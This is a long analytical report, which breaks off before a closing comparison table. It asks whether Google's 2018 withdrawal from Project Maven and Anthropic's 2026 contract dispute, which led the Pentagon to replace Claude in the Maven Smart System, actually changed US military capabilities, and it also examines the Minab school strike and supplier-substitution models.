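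Sankar said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours. If those 50 people worked 40-hour weeks, that is about a thousandfold reduction in hours. Sankar was speaking for the company that sells the software, and he did not say how the reduction was measured. CSIS's tenfold figure is smaller, but it counts targets struck rather than hours of work, so the two can't be compared directly.

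Nobody seriously disputes that MSS made planning faster, but it is less clear whether this helped the United States win. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led Central Command, reportedly told the White House by July that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, yet the war was still going on in November. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. He also warned that faster planning leaves people very little time to check each target.

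### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars, a group that documents civilian deaths in war, has identified at least 157 people killed, 123 of them children. The evidence points firmly to the United States, although President Trump blamed Iran. The weapon was a Tomahawk cruise missile, which no other country in the war is known to operate, according to Just Security. US officials have also confirmed American involvement to several news organisations.

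The error fairly clearly came from outdated US databases, which still listed the school as a military site. Its land had once belonged to a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Satellite photos showed separate walls and entrances by 2017, and a football pitch and playground markings in 2018. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that did not connect to the main targeting database.

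Maven's role is harder to establish. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises the most detailed account, a Bloomberg investigation from September 2026. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that staff had entered the site into MSS with other candidates, and that it came out as a recommended target for the first day. Some users expected the software to flag old or contradictory records, though it is not clear why.

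In an earlier CNN report, by contrast, three sources said that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain warnings to re-verify outdated intelligence, and that officials ignored them for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Both accounts could be true if the warnings appeared in a separate program that analysts used before a site reached MSS. If they appeared in MSS itself, the failure was that people overrode the software's warnings, not that they trusted it too much.

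Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data. After the strike, however, Palantir added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, which have reportedly caught some already. Such a check was therefore technically possible, though the Pentagon may not have asked for one. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely request such features and therefore don't get them.

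People had also removed other safeguards. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from the Pentagon's remaining teams reviewed the site before the strike. Sources told Semafor that people were at fault (*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). That is probably right, but it does little to settle whether Maven contributed, since the officials who blame overreliance on Maven are also describing a human mistake. A United Nations fact-finding mission held the United States responsible, finding reasonable grounds to believe that it had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack.

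The known error was in a database record, and these accounts do not trace it to a detection model of the kind Google built. If the Bloomberg account is right, the platform carried a bad record into a strike plan in minutes, when the same work had once taken hours and left more time for someone to question it. The Pentagon's findings might resolve this, but it had not released them by 26 November 2026. Members of Congress have said that the investigating officer submitted a first version in April and that Central Command has held it since, Egypt Independent reported.

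## Did Google's departure change what the military could do?

Losing a supplier can delay a programme, make it work worse or raise its cost, even if the programme survives. Project Maven's survival without Google therefore doesn't prove that the company's refusal changed nothing, though some people think it does.

### Existence, timing, quality and cost

A refusal can affect whether the military gets a capability, when it gets it, how well it works and what it costs. Chris Lynch ran the Pentagon's Defense Digital Service, an in-house team of software experts. In an interview for the Center for Public Integrity's *The Pentagon tries to win hearts and minds in Silicon Valley*, he said the Pentagon would go ahead with AI even if it had to rely on lesser experts. He predicted that those experts would build a "far less capable product", whose mistakes might put soldiers in danger.

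The military needs only one willing company that can build a working system, so one company's refusal may not stop it from getting the capability. The refusal can still affect timing, quality and cost, which depend on which company agrees, how soon it can start and what it charges. The result may even be better, if the military finds a better supplier only because its first choice withdrew.

A programme that stays on schedule after losing a supplier may still cost more. For example, the Pentagon could avoid a delay by paying two companies to work on the same problem.

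### The chance that someone else agrees

A simple model shows why the number of other suppliers matters so much for existence. Suppose that n companies could do the work, and that each would agree with probability p, whatever the others decide. The chance that they all refuse is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one agrees is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

The table sets p at 0.6, which is only an illustration, and shows what happens when one company rules itself out.

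| Able suppliers at the start | Chance that at least one agrees | Chance after one company rules itself out |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99% | 97% |
| 3 | 94% | 84% |
| 2 | 84% | 60% |
| 1 | 60% | 0% |

One refusal lowers the buyer's chance of finding a willing supplier by less than two percentage points when five suppliers are able to do the work, but by 24 points when only two are. The same refusal therefore has about 16 times as large an effect in the second case.

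Google had already agreed to work on Maven, so the Pentagon's chance of having a supplier in early 2018 was 100 percent. Google's departure lowers that chance by about 3 percentage points if four other companies remain and by 40 points if only one does, so a refusal still matters more when there are fewer alternatives.

In 2018, many suppliers could build a basic detection model. A start-up had built the $120,000 demonstration that won over Robert Work before Maven began. PBS News Hour named three large companies that had competed with Google for the work. Officials told the Center for Public Integrity that more than a dozen large defence firms offered to take over after Google's announcement. If twelve such firms could do the work and each had an independent 60% chance of agreeing, the chance that all of them would refuse would be about 1 in 60,000.

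The weak point in that calculation is the word "able", because the number of able suppliers falls as the buyer demands higher quality. Dozens of companies could probably have built a detector that worked some of the time, but if the Pentagon wanted the best computer vision in the world, it may have had only three or four to choose from, and Cukor thought it had one. Officials told the same outlet that the technology giants did the best work in machine learning, and that the military could not get it from its usual contractors the way it gets jets and bombs.

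But Cukor had wanted more of Google than its cloud division, the only part that agreed to work with him. When Google left, Maven lost the cloud division's team, which was easier to replace than the one Cukor had imagined.

### When one refusal changes other companies' minds

The formula assumes that each company decides independently of the others, which is unrealistic. Technology companies hire from the same pool of engineers, who read the same news, so a successful protest at one company may encourage employees elsewhere to protest too.

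Suppose that five companies each independently have a 60 percent chance of agreeing to do the work. The chance that at least one agrees is 99 percent. If one company refuses and its example halves the other four's chances to 30 percent each, the chance that at least one agrees falls to 76 percent. Losing the first company accounts for less than two points of that drop, and its influence on the others accounts for about 21.

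In an internal memo sent to about 50 people on 28 June 2018, Pentagon officials wrote that the Defense Department had "stumbled unprepared into a contest over the strategic narrative" and could lose the experts it needed. The Center for Public Integrity, which obtained the memo, found frustration, distress and even anger inside the department. Its sources mostly feared that other engineers would follow the example of Google's, and they said less about Maven's schedule.

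A refusal can also make rivals more willing, because the customer still has money to spend and they face one fewer competitor. The buyer may also offer more money. If each of the four remaining companies' chance of agreeing rises from 0.6 to 0.8, the chance that at least one agrees is 99.8 percent, slightly higher than before anyone refused.

The evidence from 2018 to 2020 fits this second story better. The defence firms came forward within months, and Microsoft and Amazon later built models for the programme. Apple ended a start-up's Maven work in early 2020, but nothing suggests it was following Google. Wingfield and Gold, in *Apple Ends AI Startup’s Work on ‘Project Maven’ After Acquisition*, note that Apple had always shown less interest in military contracts than its competitors.

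The Pentagon may not even have needed to pay more. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, draws on interviews with companies that had worked on the Maven Smart System. Some had started work before signing a contract, and a few had knowingly worked at a loss. Their reasons included the technical challenge and a belief that the project mattered for national security.

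### What a delay costs

If a substitute does arrive, the next thing to ask is how long the buyer waited. Replacement time is the time between a supplier's withdrawal and the moment a substitute performs the same function in use. A rough estimate of the harm to the buyer is:

cost of delay = replacement time × value of the capability per month

Google expected about $15 million for 18 months of work, or roughly $830,000 a month. If the work was worth at least its price, a six-month gap would have deprived the Pentagon of capability worth at least $5 million. That is a small sum for the Pentagon, but a contract's price is a poor measure of value when lives may depend on the work.

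The formula also gives every month equal value, but a month of Maven's software was worth more in mid-2022 than in 2018. Many analysts ignored the detection models in 2018. In mid-2022, if the busier days were typical, Ukraine would have received thousands fewer intelligence packages on Russian forces in a month without MSS.

A temporary gap in 2019 would therefore have done little harm, provided the team then caught up. A lasting delay would have done much more. If losing Google pushed every later step back by six months, the software that American officers used when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, when they needed it most, was the version they could have had in August 2021. Anyone who thinks Google's departure did serious harm needs to show that it caused a lasting delay.

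### Maven kept running

Whether the capability would exist at all is the easiest of the four questions to settle. Maven's software reached more than 60 sites in 2018, at least eight of them in Afghanistan, according to Kraus. By then it was processing text, photos, security-camera feeds and video from surveillance balloons as well as drone footage. Google was under contract for all of that year, so this growth is weaker evidence that the company was dispensable than people often suggest.

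The military kept using Maven after Google's contract ended in March 2019. According to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, it used Maven in the October 2019 operation that killed Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the head of the Islamic State, and again in the January 2020 drone strike on the Iranian general Qassem Suleimani.

A month later, the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2020), which explains the Pentagon's research spending to Congress, listed Maven's "Sprint 2" video models as running at 40 sites. The programme had probably not shrunk from the 60 sites Kraus gives for 2018, because the 40 sites are those with one version of the video software, while Kraus's figure appears to cover everything Maven had fielded.

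### How long the gaps lasted

Google's departure left almost no gap for the detection models it had already delivered, because another company maintained them afterward. Manson told The Wire China that this company was the Seattle start-up Xnor.ai, confirming what the trade press had only implied.

The second interruption, when Apple bought Xnor.ai and ended that company's Maven work, was more abrupt. If the military depended heavily on Google's old models, it should have had trouble in early 2020. Nobody has reported how long the interruption lasted or whether units in the field noticed. By then the Maven team was already paying Microsoft and Clarifai for new models, so it had possible replacements, though it is unknown how finished they were.

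Manson told Hendrix that Palantir's pilot for the platform took roughly six months, well under the nine months' notice Google gave. But a pilot isn't a working product, and the Army's 18th Airborne Corps did not start testing MSS for targeting until 2020.

Not all of the time until 2020 counts as delay, because Google had hardly begun its own interface in June 2018 and would have needed time to build it, connect it to military systems and win over sceptical officers. The delay is the time between when Google's platform would have been ready, which nobody knows, and when Palantir's was. If Google would have been slower than Palantir, the military got a platform sooner because Google left.

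Maven could also replace companies quickly because of how it hired them. Probasco confirmed that at least 21 companies helped develop MSS between 2018 and 2023, and some people she interviewed put the number as high as 70. ECS Federal, the prime contractor, regularly added and dropped companies. Work ran in 90-day cycles, and the team often gave several companies the same task to see whose approach worked best. At various times Maven had two interface developers, two cloud providers and several makers of computer-vision models. A programme that already has competing suppliers can lose one and give its task to another without holding a new competition.

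Probasco set out to explain a success and relied heavily on people who had produced it, so her study may understate the setbacks. It includes no estimate of any delay caused by Google's exit.

### What officials said about a setback

The strongest warnings came in the first weeks. In June 2018, Work, who had signed Maven's founding memo and had since left government, said the withdrawal put American lives at risk, according to Defense One's *Google’s Withdrawal from Pentagon AI Project Risks US Lives, Says Work* (2018). Tadjdeh reported in *Google Versus The Pentagon* that current and former officials feared "disastrous effects". At a conference, Work said drone analysis might save 500 Americans, 500 allies or 500 innocent civilians from an attack.

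Work's main evidence was the shortage of analysts. He said that when a drone filmed a whole city with a wide-area sensor called Gorgon Stare, three teams of seven people working constantly could analyse only 15 percent of the video. This is a good argument that the military needed Maven, but it doesn't help much in judging whether Maven needed Google, which would keep working on the project for another nine months in any case.

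In November 2019, eight months after the contract ended, General Jack Shanahan, who had directed Maven, called the episode "a little bit of a canary in a coal mine", according to FedScoop's *Google’s departure from Project Maven was a ‘little bit of a canary’*. He said he was glad it had happened then and not on the verge of a conflict, when the military would be asking for help. He also said his team was very pleased with the products it had received from Google, and he mentioned no delay.

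Both men had reasons to slant their accounts. Work was speaking when public pressure might still have changed Google's mind. Shanahan was sharing a stage with Kent Walker, a senior Google executive, and wanted technology companies to work with the military again. Shanahan's account still deserves more weight, because he had run the programme and was describing what had happened, while Work was making a prediction. Kraus calls Google's exit a "major setback", but he is describing the protests and the broken partnership, and cites no deadline that Maven missed.

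One delay on record from this period was in talks about a separate policy. The Trump administration had been discussing whether to tell weapons engineers more clearly that Pentagon rules did not ban autonomy in weapons. The Center for Public Integrity reported that the dispute over Maven "at least temporarily halted" those talks, and that the department's leaders first sought to win over an advisory board of technology executives. Google's employees may therefore have slowed the Pentagon's work on autonomous weapons, which many of them feared more than drone video, without slowing Maven.

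The DoD Inspector General has not settled whether Google's departure slowed Project Maven. In its 2022 evaluation, the office found that Maven's developers produced an improved algorithm every six months, a healthy pace for a programme that had recently lost a major supplier. But the evaluators were checking whether the team monitored its contracts properly, and the unredacted parts of their published report do not measure any delay. The office's *Evaluation of the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2019), issued eight months after Google left, is a more promising source, but it is classified.

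### Other reasons Maven was slow

Maven ran into long delays, but most of the known ones had nothing to do with Google. Manson told Hendrix that the team had to fit its algorithms into old military systems, before cloud computing was common there, and get them through many security checks. The team also struggled with training data. Years of drone video was stored in cupboards, in forms that newer systems couldn't use. Manson told The Wire China that the team first asked military volunteers to label images, and that some got so fed up they scrawled expletives on them. Indo-Pacific Command, which would lead any war with China, took years to accept Maven.

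These obstacles limit how much time Google could have saved. If security checks prevent a base from installing a new model for six months, a model that arrives three months late causes no delay there. Losing a supplier slows the whole programme only when everything else is ready, which was probably rare in 2018 and 2019.

### Were the substitutes worse?

Google was involved for most of Maven's first two years, and during the early trials more than half of the software's detections were wrong. In one live raid, an algorithm detected a person hiding in the bushes whom none of the human analysts had seen. But the software was not yet dependable, so losing any one supplier's models could not have deprived the military of a dependable tool.

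Maven's later models are harder to compare with those Google might have built had it stayed. The models kept failing for years after Google left. Manson told The Wire China that algorithms that had become good enough in the desert recognised almost nothing in the Philippines, where the background was mostly green, and their accuracy fell to 30 percent or lower. In Ukraine in 2022, they could not recognise tanks or tell an intact tank from one that had lost its turret, and detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 percent.

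Someone who believes that Google's exit hurt Maven could argue that the company's engineers might have taught the video models to find heavy weapons. In February 2020 officials told Congress that they were adapting the models to find tanks, artillery and missile launchers, according to the Office of the Secretary of Defense. Two years later, when it mattered, the models still couldn't find them.

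The eventual solution makes this doubtful. The Maven team collected new satellite images, including pictures of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv, and had its existing suppliers retrain their models. The scores then began to recover. The models had mainly lacked the right pictures. Better engineers can build a model that is somewhat more accurate on unfamiliar scenes, but Google would have trained on the same desert footage as everyone else.

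Soldiers also told Probasco that they switched algorithms off when they noticed the results getting worse. In one case changing weather was the cause, and the developers quickly improved the model. This suggests that quick access to a willing developer may matter as much as the developer's talent. Google's engineers were probably more talented than most, but after the spring of 2018 many of their colleagues wanted them to stop working on the project. Shanahan said some of the engineers felt almost ostracised.

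A proper test would run Google's last models and their successors on the same footage and count the errors. The Pentagon may have such scores, since it paid MORSE Corporation to test Maven's algorithms continuously, but it has not published any. Even if it did, they would be hard to interpret. Manson said Maven's team had no baseline for human performance, so for a long time it could not tell whether its algorithms did better or worse than the analysts they were meant to help.

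### What the Pentagon paid

Google's departure did not lead the Pentagon to scale Maven back. In the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019), published a month before Google's contract ended, officials requested $221.2 million in research money for Maven for the 2020 fiscal year, which they described as an increase. In the same document, they projected $45.3 million for 2021, but they later requested $250.1 million for that year, more than five times as much.

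Budget requests reflect what officials wanted rather than what the software could do. Part of the increase may even have come from losing Google, if the replacements charged more, but probably not a large part. Google had expected $15 million. If replacing its work had cost twice as much, the extra $15 million would have been about 7 percent of the 2020 request. Most of the growth is easier to explain by Maven's new tasks, which included satellite sensors, captured documents and underwater sound.

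Google's departure also took up officials' time and attention, which are harder to measure. The Defense Department spent much of 2018 trying to repair its reputation in Silicon Valley, and senior officials had less time to run Maven because they were explaining it to engineers.

### The missing comparison

None of this evidence can show how Maven would have developed if Google had stayed. To measure the difference, a researcher would need a close comparison, such as a similar programme that began at the same time and kept its main supplier, but the Pentagon had no such programme. A detailed schedule from before June 2018 would also help to show which milestones Maven later missed, but none is public.

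Without a comparison, it remains unknown whether Google would have built better models by 2020 or whether the desert footage would have held it back just as much. It is also unknown whether its platform would have been ready before Palantir's, or would have worked at all. Some companies may have decided not to bid because of the protests at Google, but contract records would not show those decisions. *The Business of Military AI*, a Brennan Center for Justice report (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), says the Pentagon often hides from Congress even basic information about how well its AI works, so outsiders are unlikely to learn the answers soon.

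Google's exit did not stop Maven, and it probably did not delay the whole programme for long. People who were angry at Google had good reason to mention a long delay, but their accounts don't describe one. A delay of a few months could easily have gone unrecorded.

### Would ten people in Kabul have lived?

In August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians. A former member of the Maven team wrote on LinkedIn that the ten would still be alive if Google's resistance had not delayed the effort to put AI on military drone feeds. Kraus, who reports the post, adds that the military carried out the strike without any help from Maven.

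For the claim to be true, four things must all hold.

1. Google's resistance delayed Maven.
2. Without that delay, Maven would have been running on the drone video used for this strike.
3. The software would have shown something that revealed the mistake.
4. The people in charge would have noticed it in time and called off the strike.

The first premise is possible but undocumented. The post may be based on a delay that never became public, but that delay would still have to be separated from those caused by old computers, security checks and bad data.

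The second premise is weaker. Google's contract had ended 29 months earlier, so any delay must have lasted a long time to matter. Maven was also already in use in Kabul, where *Point, click, destroy* reports that it estimated the size of the crowd at the airfield during the evacuation. By February 2020 its models were running at sites that handled video from the MQ-9, a large armed drone. Something else may have kept it off this video feed, such as a decision about which units should get it first. A defender of the claim could fairly reply that a more mature Maven would have been on every feed by then, but that makes the argument depend even more on the length of an unmeasured delay.

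The third premise depends on what kind of mistake the military made. If nobody noticed the people near the target, boxes around them could have saved their lives. The person in the bushes shows that Maven could sometimes detect what analysts missed. If the crew saw the people and wrongly believed they were dangerous, the boxes would not have helped, because labeling someone as a person does not show whether they are a civilian. Afghanistan was at least familiar ground for Maven, so its accuracy might not have collapsed there as it did in the Philippines and Ukraine.

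The fourth premise is that a warning on a screen would have persuaded a crew that was already preparing to fire. But some of Maven's first users had disconnected it, and others switched off algorithms they did not trust.

If each premise has a 70 percent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are true, the whole claim has only a 24 percent chance. Seventy percent is generous for at least the first two. The evidence does not come close to justifying the post author's certainty.

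A more modest version of the claim is reasonable. A Google engineer who had opposed the contract complained that people always say AI will save lives without explaining how. Kraus answers that AI can spot civilians and warning signs that humans miss, which is possible. Over many strikes, better detection would probably prevent some mistakes. But another Maven team member went further, telling Manson that "the machine can't be worse than a human". By the Pentagon's own 2024 figures, he was wrong, since human analysts identified objects correctly far more often than Maven did.

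Even the modest version leaves out a possible harm. Kraus also points out that faster targeting may lead commanders to order more strikes, including in places where civilians are at risk. If Google had stayed and Maven had matured sooner, the military might have avoided some mistaken strikes in Afghanistan but also carried out strikes it otherwise wouldn't have had time to plan.

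## Anthropic's refusal in 2026 and the replacement of Claude in Maven

Google was easy to replace partly because many companies could build a detection model in 2018. Anthropic should have been much harder to replace, because at the start of 2026 its language model, Claude, was the only frontier model (one of the most capable AI models of its time) publicly known to be running on the military's classified networks. Claude also did the language work in the Maven Smart System (MSS). The Pentagon still replaced Claude in a little over seven months, and kept using it in a war during that time.

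### What Anthropic refused

Claude reached the military through a partnership that Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon's cloud division announced in November 2024. According to Genbeta's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), the partners offered Claude to intelligence and defence agencies on computers certified for classified data. In summer 2025 Anthropic signed a Pentagon contract, which Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* reports was worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon accepted terms of service that restricted the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which attack without a human making the decision.

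When the two sides renegotiated the contract in early 2026, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop both restrictions and accept a clause allowing "any lawful use". Anthropic refused, as CSIS recounts. The clause would still have ruled out illegal surveillance, but only the law, as the government reads it, would have set the limits. Anthropic wanted its two restrictions to apply even where the law allowed more.

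Anthropic still offered Claude for every other use. A company spokesperson told Axios that the government used Claude for a wide variety of intelligence work, and that neither limit affected current operations. If that is right, the refusal did not block anything the military was then doing with Claude.

A senior Pentagon official objected that many cases would fall into a grey area under the two limits, and that the department could not negotiate each one with a supplier or risk Claude unexpectedly blocking a task. The worry is reasonable, because surveillance can be more or less "mass" and a weapon more or less autonomous, so someone has to decide where the line falls. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making", according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply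 chain risk* (2026).

The same official gave Axios an example of the interference the Pentagon feared. The official said that after the January raid that captured Venezuelan President Nicolás Maduro, an Anthropic executive asked Palantir whether Claude had been involved, in a way that implied disapproval. Anthropic denied discussing specific operations with the Pentagon, or with other companies beyond routine technical matters, and outsiders cannot tell which account is true.

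### Refusing a term and refusing a project

Google wanted to leave Maven. Anthropic wanted to stay, with two exceptions, and the government ended the relationship.

If the Pentagon had given way in 2026, it would have kept Claude for everything except the two restricted uses. It lost Claude for ordinary intelligence work because Anthropic refused the clause and the government refused to buy on any other terms. It would therefore be a mistake to attribute the whole loss to Anthropic when estimating the counterfactual impact of its refusal.

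The Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's limits on Claude's use in 2025, and it kept using Claude for months after the break, so it could evidently live with the arrangement for a while. This weakens one possible defense of the Pentagon, that the second decision followed from the first because no army should depend on a tool whose maker may object to how it is used. The Pentagon may still have had good reasons not to want the arrangement permanently.

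The two refusals also had different aims. Google's protesters wanted their company out of "the business of war", and Google could largely achieve that by leaving, whoever took over the work. Anthropic was trying to prevent two particular uses of its model. The effect of its refusal therefore depends on both whether the military now has a good substitute for Claude and whether that substitute comes with similar limits. OpenAI, for example, first accepted the Pentagon's terms and then added surveillance limits after a backlash, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*.

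### What Claude did in Maven

Mathews (2026) reported in Fortune that the Pentagon used Claude mainly through Palantir. Inside MSS, Claude answered questions about the data, summarised documents and helped draft courses of action.

Press accounts of the Iran war made Claude's role sound larger. Outlook Business' *US Military Was Using Anthropic Models as It Bombed Iran* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used Claude for intelligence, target identification and combat simulations. Futurism's *Killer Claude* repeats a Washington Post report that "the system" produced precise coordinates for missile strikes and ranked them by importance. That system was MSS with Claude built in. MSS also contains detection models and a recommendation algorithm unrelated to Anthropic, so a reader could easily credit Claude with work that other parts of the software did.

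Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that Claude's role was more modest. She said it sat on top of existing software, worked more like a chatbot than an independent agent, and had no connection to anything that could fire a weapon. Her account fits the New York Times report that Claude helped identify points of interest but did not directly create targets.

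If Kahn is right, Maven's map, detection models and weapon rankings should have kept working without Claude, but analysts would have had to read more documents and find patterns themselves. One unnamed official estimated that language models make targeting five times faster. If so, losing Claude could have slowed analysts a great deal at a time when the Pentagon was planning hundreds of strikes a day.

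### Why removal was slow

A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it is "simple to swap out the models". This is probably true in a narrow sense. Palantir's platform passes a user's question to a language model and displays the answer. An engineer can direct the question to a different model in minutes, but three other jobs involved in the replacement take longer.

The substitute first needs permission to run on a classified network. Kahn called software changes inside the Pentagon "excruciating" and said even installing Microsoft Office takes many months. Palantir's commercial customers can choose from a catalogue of models, but in early 2026 the classified version of that catalogue seems to have had only one frontier model. Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, admitted that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor". He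 said he could not simply turn on another model because connecting one to these protected systems takes a lot of work.

Engineers then have to rebuild whatever they built around the old model. Days after the break, Jeans and Stone reported for Reuters that MSS used multiple prompts and workflows built with Anthropic's technology. A prompt is the written instruction that a program sends to a language model, and a workflow links several such steps. One of the reporters' sources said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software.

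Suppose one step uses Claude to turn forty intercepted messages into a list of places and times, and the next step puts the list on a map. The engineers will have adjusted the prompt until the map software could read the list. A different model may write the dates in another order or add a sentence of explanation. The second step then fails or puts a point in the wrong place. Engineers can fix this, but they have to test every workflow to find where it happens.

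Finally, users have to learn the new model's faults. People who had worked with Claude for months knew which prompts gave poor results and which answers needed a second look, and those who had built the most elaborate workflows had the most to relearn. Kahn worried about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, because users would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones.

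This last problem may not show up as a delay. A command can report that it has moved to a new model on the day it switches, even if its analysts are catching fewer errors than they did the month before.

### From the break to the last use

On 27 February 2026, about an hour before the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic to back down, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then said he was labelling the company a supply-chain risk (Michigan Public, *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic*, 2026). The formal notice followed in early March, Anthropic sued on 9 March, and a federal appeals court upheld the label in September (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

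The orders were inconsistent about timing. Trump told agencies to "immediately cease" using Claude but also gave them six months to phase it out. Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, "effective immediately", but gave the company six months to hand its services over to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026).

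The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day. Two sources confirmed to CBS News that American forces had used Claude in the attack that weekend and were still using it (*Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military*). The phase-out period had barely begun, and the military was allowed to use Claude until the end of August. Several outlets wrote that the military had used Claude "despite" a ban, which is a fair description of Trump's first sentence but leaves out the phase-out period.

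Anthropic did not try to stop it. Amodei said one priority was that troops not lose important tools "in the middle of major combat operations". The company had been discussing a smooth transition with the Pentagon in case they reached no agreement.

OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours of the blacklisting, and Google and SpaceX, which supplies xAI's Grok models, reached agreements over the following months. Installing the models took longer. On 17 March Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said it would take more than a month to start moving operations in Iran off Anthropic's products, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). In June, more than three months after OpenAI's announcement, the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon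 Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Most of that time presumably went on the approvals and rebuilding still needed after a contract is signed.

Some parts of the military stopped sooner than others. On 20 March a Marine Corps colonel told Rozouvan and Barton that the Corps would not use Claude in MSS (*US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*). The colonel may have been describing a plan for new users rather than the removal of anything already in place.

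Claude was still in use at the end of August. On 5 October, 220 days after the break and more than five weeks after the six months ran out, a Pentagon official told the BBC that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products. BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) noted that the reason for the delay was unclear.

### When did Claude leave Maven?

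The department-wide end date is fairly well established, but the date for Maven and the effect of the change are disputed.

| Who | Date | What they said | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emil Michael, Pentagon | 10 September | All Maven work had moved "months ago", and about 90 percent of the classified work overall | Led the negotiations that broke down |
| Former officials and contractors, mostly anonymous | Early October | The military used Claude for intelligence work and for operations against Iran until late September | Each may know only some of the systems, and some may have disliked the ban |
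| Unnamed Pentagon official | 5 October | The department had stopped using Anthropic's products | The department was already past its own deadline |
| Shyam Sankar, Palantir | 11 October | The Pentagon had already replaced Claude, with no operational impact | Palantir sells the platform and promotes the ease of switching models |

Vincent (2026) reports Michael's account in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Michael's 90 percent figure resolves part of the conflict. If a tenth of the classified work was still on Anthropic's models on 10 September, his account is consistent with people using Claude against Iran two weeks later, as long as they used it outside Maven. But Genbeta, summarising the BBC's report, says Claude was still in Maven more than a month after the deadline, which conflicts with Michael's account.

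The accounts from Michael and the BBC's sources could still both be true if "transitioned" meant only that every Maven user had access to a substitute, even if some still used Claude. Sankar told CBS that people building applications on the platform choose their own models, according to Stan, so old and new models may have run side by side over the summer. Different commands also have their own deployments of MSS, and Central Command, which was fighting the war, had the most reason to keep using a tool that worked. Michael may have been describing most of Maven, while the BBC's sources may have been describing Central Command's deployment, which mattered most at the time.

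The BBC's sources are probably more reliable than Michael about when use of Claude ended. Several of them agreed, and the department did not tell the BBC until October that use had ended. Michael had led the failed talks with Anthropic, so he had an interest in showing that the migration was quick and the break did little harm. He may well be right that substitutes were working in Maven by the summer, but he gave no date and no figures for Maven itself.

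### Did the military lose anything?

Sankar's claim that the change had "no operational impact" is plausible but easy to read too much into. The Pentagon kept Claude until it had a replacement, so Maven was never without a language model, and a transition with several months of overlap should go fairly smoothly. His claim also leaves out the work of rebuilding the software, which fell at least partly on Palantir's engineers rather than on troops.

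Palantir has a commercial reason to describe models as interchangeable. It doesn't train frontier models, and Axios' *The revolt against U.S. AI labs* (2026) describes it as increasingly competing with OpenAI and Anthropic to be the platform through which governments and companies use AI. If customers believe one model is as good as another, the platform becomes the valuable part. Sankar said in the same interview that the freedom to switch models was driving Palantir's commercial growth. In March, before the rebuilding, the company's chief executive, Alex Karp, had said only that its products would "probably" work with other language models in future.

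Michael went further than Sankar, saying that the change had improved Maven. He said its users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's models and found Grok much faster than either. Users may have said this, but he did not specify which version of Claude they meant. Comparing a new model with one that the military had stopped updating would mostly reflect the difference in their ages. A faster model also isn't necessarily more accurate, and accuracy can matter more than speed in targeting.

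Some evidence points the other way, though it is no stronger. In February a senior official conceded to Axios that rival companies were "just behind" in specialised government applications. The BBC's sources called Claude fundamental for processing large amounts of information. Both statements describe Claude's usefulness before the military had seriously tried the alternatives, and OpenAI, Google and xAI all had months to improve their models before the migration ended.

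An official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a paid Claude account at home could replace four hours on government systems. That complaint isn't relevant to this argument, because the official was comparing Claude with GenAI.mil, a separate platform for unclassified work, and was mainly objecting to missing features, such as the ability to build agents or to use the tool inside an email inbox. The official would probably have had much the same complaint if GenAI.mil had run on Claude.

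Better evidence would not be hard to collect. The system's usage records should show the last day anyone in MSS queried Claude. Testers could give Claude and its successors the same intelligence documents and count the missed facts, invented facts and minutes saved. Palantir knows how many hours its engineers spent on the rebuilding. The Pentagon and Palantir have published none of this, and most of the people who have described the change either helped carry it out or spoke anonymously.

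### Compared with Google's departure

The table below compares the two cases. In both, the supplier kept working for months after the break, so neither shows what would have happened if a company had stopped immediately.

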